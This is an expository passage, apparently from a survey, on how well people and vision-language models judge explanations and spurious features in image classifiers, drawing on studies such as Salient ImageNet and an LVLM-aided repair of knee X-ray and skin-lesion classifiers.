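*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods. A good score would mean that an explanation contains useful information, but only an experiment with people can show whether they notice it.

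Poor explanations can also mislead people. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied five of a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its answers for seven new pictures. In one task, the classifier had a deliberately biased way of telling huskies from wolves. Some participants saw uninformative explanations, to check whether any explanation would help just by making people pay more attention. These explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers. Clusters can mislead people in a similar way, because an algorithm like k-means returns groups whether or not the network has separate strategies.

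### Repeated backgrounds in railway pictures

People usually inspect a strategy cluster by looking at a small set of similar pictures. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested how people interpret such sets. Their 59 participants, recruited through a university, evaluated a simulated AI system that labelled scenes of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. After each decision, participants saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the system similarly. They then rated how well the system had done its job, from 0 to 100.

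The researchers had put the sets together by hand. Each of four features matched the original scene either in all five pictures or in only two or three. A feature that matches in all five suggests that the system relies on it. The background had nothing to do with the danger, so a set with the same background in all five pictures should have lowered the rating.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
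|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, and the one for background is not (p = 0.10). Most people didn't react to the background, rather than having opposite preferences that cancelled out in the average. For 40 of the 59, the two ratings differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred the repeated background, and 5 preferred the varied one.

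When the distance from the tracks varied, the participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They therefore rated a system that seemed to use the background instead of the distance higher than one that seemed to use neither. They did so even though a training video had warned them that very similar pictures are a reason to doubt that a system will work in new scenes.

Müller and Klausing suggest that the participants answered an easier question. They may have considered which features matter for danger, decided that the background doesn't, and ignored it. This would be a serious problem for anyone inspecting strategy clusters, because a person doing the classifier's task themselves would ignore spurious features.

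The participants were not railway or AI experts, and they rated the system's overall performance without having to say which features it used. Asking them directly about the features might have produced better answers. The rating scale may also have added noise. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) argues that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people don't agree on what each point on the scale means. In its experiments on networks with built-in prototypes, crowd workers chose the better of two prototypes instead.

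There is also a good reason not to react to a repeated background. Unless that background is fairly rare in the dataset, its repetition doesn't suggest that the system relies on it. If 90% of the pictures share a background, five pictures picked at random will all show it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). If 20% share it, this will happen 0.03% of the time. All the pictures in the experiment came from one railway testing facility, so some participants may have expected the scenery to repeat. Someone who sees only a cluster can't tell how common its background is in the dataset. It would help to show random pictures from the same class beside the cluster, as Johnson and colleagues did with their 40 photos of each object.

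An earlier experiment with 33 participants, reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), found a related preference. Some sets showed people doing various things on or near the tracks, which could mean that a system has learned to recognise danger whatever the person is doing. But participants rated these sets lower than sets that matched the original action, and about the same as sets that all showed the same wrong action. People who prefer uniform sets may approve a tight strategy cluster because its pictures look alike, even if the similarity comes from a spurious feature.

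### Majority votes on ImageNet features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) comes closest to having several people judge the same strategy. Singla and Feizi chose the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Each feature was a unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, and its importance was its average activation times its weight to the class, as in the toy network. For each feature, five crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps and altered copies that exaggerated the feature. The workers said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

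The workers found 160 spurious features among the 1,160. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended the work to the other 768 classes and brought the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

This task is easier than judging a strategy because the workers only had to say where a feature was. The researchers had already decided that anything outside the object is spurious. Under this rule, a hurdle is spurious for the class "horse", while the size of a follicle would not be, because it belongs to the follicle. Singla and Feizi add that their approach might miss features with no particular location, such as gender.

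The follow-up also asked workers whether each feature's heatmaps highlighted the same thing in a larger set of pictures. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the features that belonged to the object and 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the spurious features were somewhat less consistent from picture to picture. These percentages do not measure whether five other workers would have reached the same verdicts about the label, because the question was only about the pictures.

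A majority vote also gives the same label to a feature that all five workers reject and one that only three reject. Measuring their agreement would take some care, because people can agree often by chance when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two workers each called 14% of features spurious at random, they would agree 76% of the time ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2$). An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only about 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same correction would matter for strategy clusters if most of them looked acceptable.

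Two more studies asked people about explanations of this kind. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged how well generated pictures matched the parts of an image that a classifier attended to. They could recognise a match without having a view on whether the classifier should use the feature. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a task in which people remove spurious concepts from two models. The instructions illustrate the problem with wolves in snow and, for one model, tell people to mark concepts that don't focus on the correct object. These participants know that something may be wrong and have a rule for recognising it, so the task is easier than noticing an unexpected strategy.

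### A vision-language model as the judge

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, to judge the clusters. Their clusters are regions of a single picture, whereas a strategy cluster is a group of pictures.

The method starts with an attribution score $\Phi_i$ for each pixel. It keeps the positive scores and turns them into shares,

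$$p_i = \frac{\max(\Phi_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\Phi_k, 0)}.$$

It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the pixels' positions, giving more weight to pixels with a larger share. This divides the picture into regions (seven in the medical tests). GPT-4o receives the picture, a map of the regions, an overlay of the two and a short human-written description of the class. It first describes what each region covers and whether that is relevant. A second prompt turns this description into a yes or no for each region. The rejected regions become a mask for RRR, the repair that penalises a classifier for sensitivity to the marked pixels.

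Koebler and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays and skin photos. They added a letter L or R to half of the training X-rays of healthy knees but to 2.5% of those with arthritis. Half of the 1,800 harmless skin lesions in the training set had a coloured bandage beside them, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones.

One check on the verdicts uses the known positions of the letters. The table gives the "verdict accuracy" of five models on the knee X-rays.

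| Model | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |

The paper defines verdict accuracy in two ways, so it is unclear what these numbers measure. The main text defines it as whether a rejected region contains part of the spurious feature, and the supplement as the share of regions with the feature that the model rejects. Suppose 100 X-rays have seven regions each, and one region in each X-ray contains a letter. A model that rejected all 700 regions would score 14% by the first definition and 100% by the second, while a model that correctly rejected a single region would score 100% by the first and 1% by the second.

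The differences between the models are still large enough to matter. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used GPT-4o mini, which came last, to name the clusters in their cluster paths. Naming clusters is a different task, but the low score is a reason to check those names. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, the newest GPT model in the comparison, so finding a letter on an X-ray is probably no longer difficult for the best models.

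As a second check, eighteen participants with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging answered 26 questions about the two datasets. They agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases. They accepted its written reasoning in 87%, but they read the reasoning before judging it, which may have influenced them. They preferred the repaired classifier's heatmaps in 86% of cases. The 88% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the participants agreed with each other.

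The third check is whether the repaired classifier does better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the figures for the repaired classifiers are averages over seven runs.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average over groups, before | Average over groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 3.0 | 19.1 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| Skin photos | 23.0 | 44.6 | 74.0 | 74.9 |

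Accuracy on the worst groups improved considerably, but for both it is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The improvement is only weak evidence that the individual verdicts were right. On the knee X-rays, the worst group gained 20 points with GPT-5's verdicts and 16 with GPT-4o's, but it also gained 9 with verdicts from GPT-4o mini, whose verdict accuracy was only 0.42.

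The gain also depends on how the method divides the picture. When the researchers divided it with a program that outlines visible objects, rather than by clustering the attributions, the gain fell from 16 points to 11, although verdict accuracy stayed at 0.87. The program often put the letter and part of the knee in the same region. As with a mixed strategy cluster, no single verdict on such a region can be right for everything in it.

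None of these checks tests whether GPT-4o can discover a spurious feature by itself. Its prompts identified bandages as spurious in the skin photos and the letters R and L as spurious in the X-rays, so it was in the same position as the people whom Adebayo and colleagues had told what to look for. People also set the standard for judging the skin photos. Under the second prompt, GPT-4o decides only whether a region focuses on the lesion, so the method rejects everything outside it. This can remove artefacts that nobody thought of, such as shadows and reflections, but it would also reject a ruler that the classifier used properly to measure the lesion.

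In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model has to look for the feature on its own. It lists hypotheses about a classifier's biases, writes code to run experiments on the classifier, and then gives a label. Its instructions include the example of a dog classifier that prefers white dogs. Experiments like these can check whether the classifier gives white dogs higher scores, which neither a description of a cluster nor agreement between people can establish. The judgment that this preference is a fault still comes from the instructions, which specify that the classifier should recognise dogs and which kinds of bias to look for.
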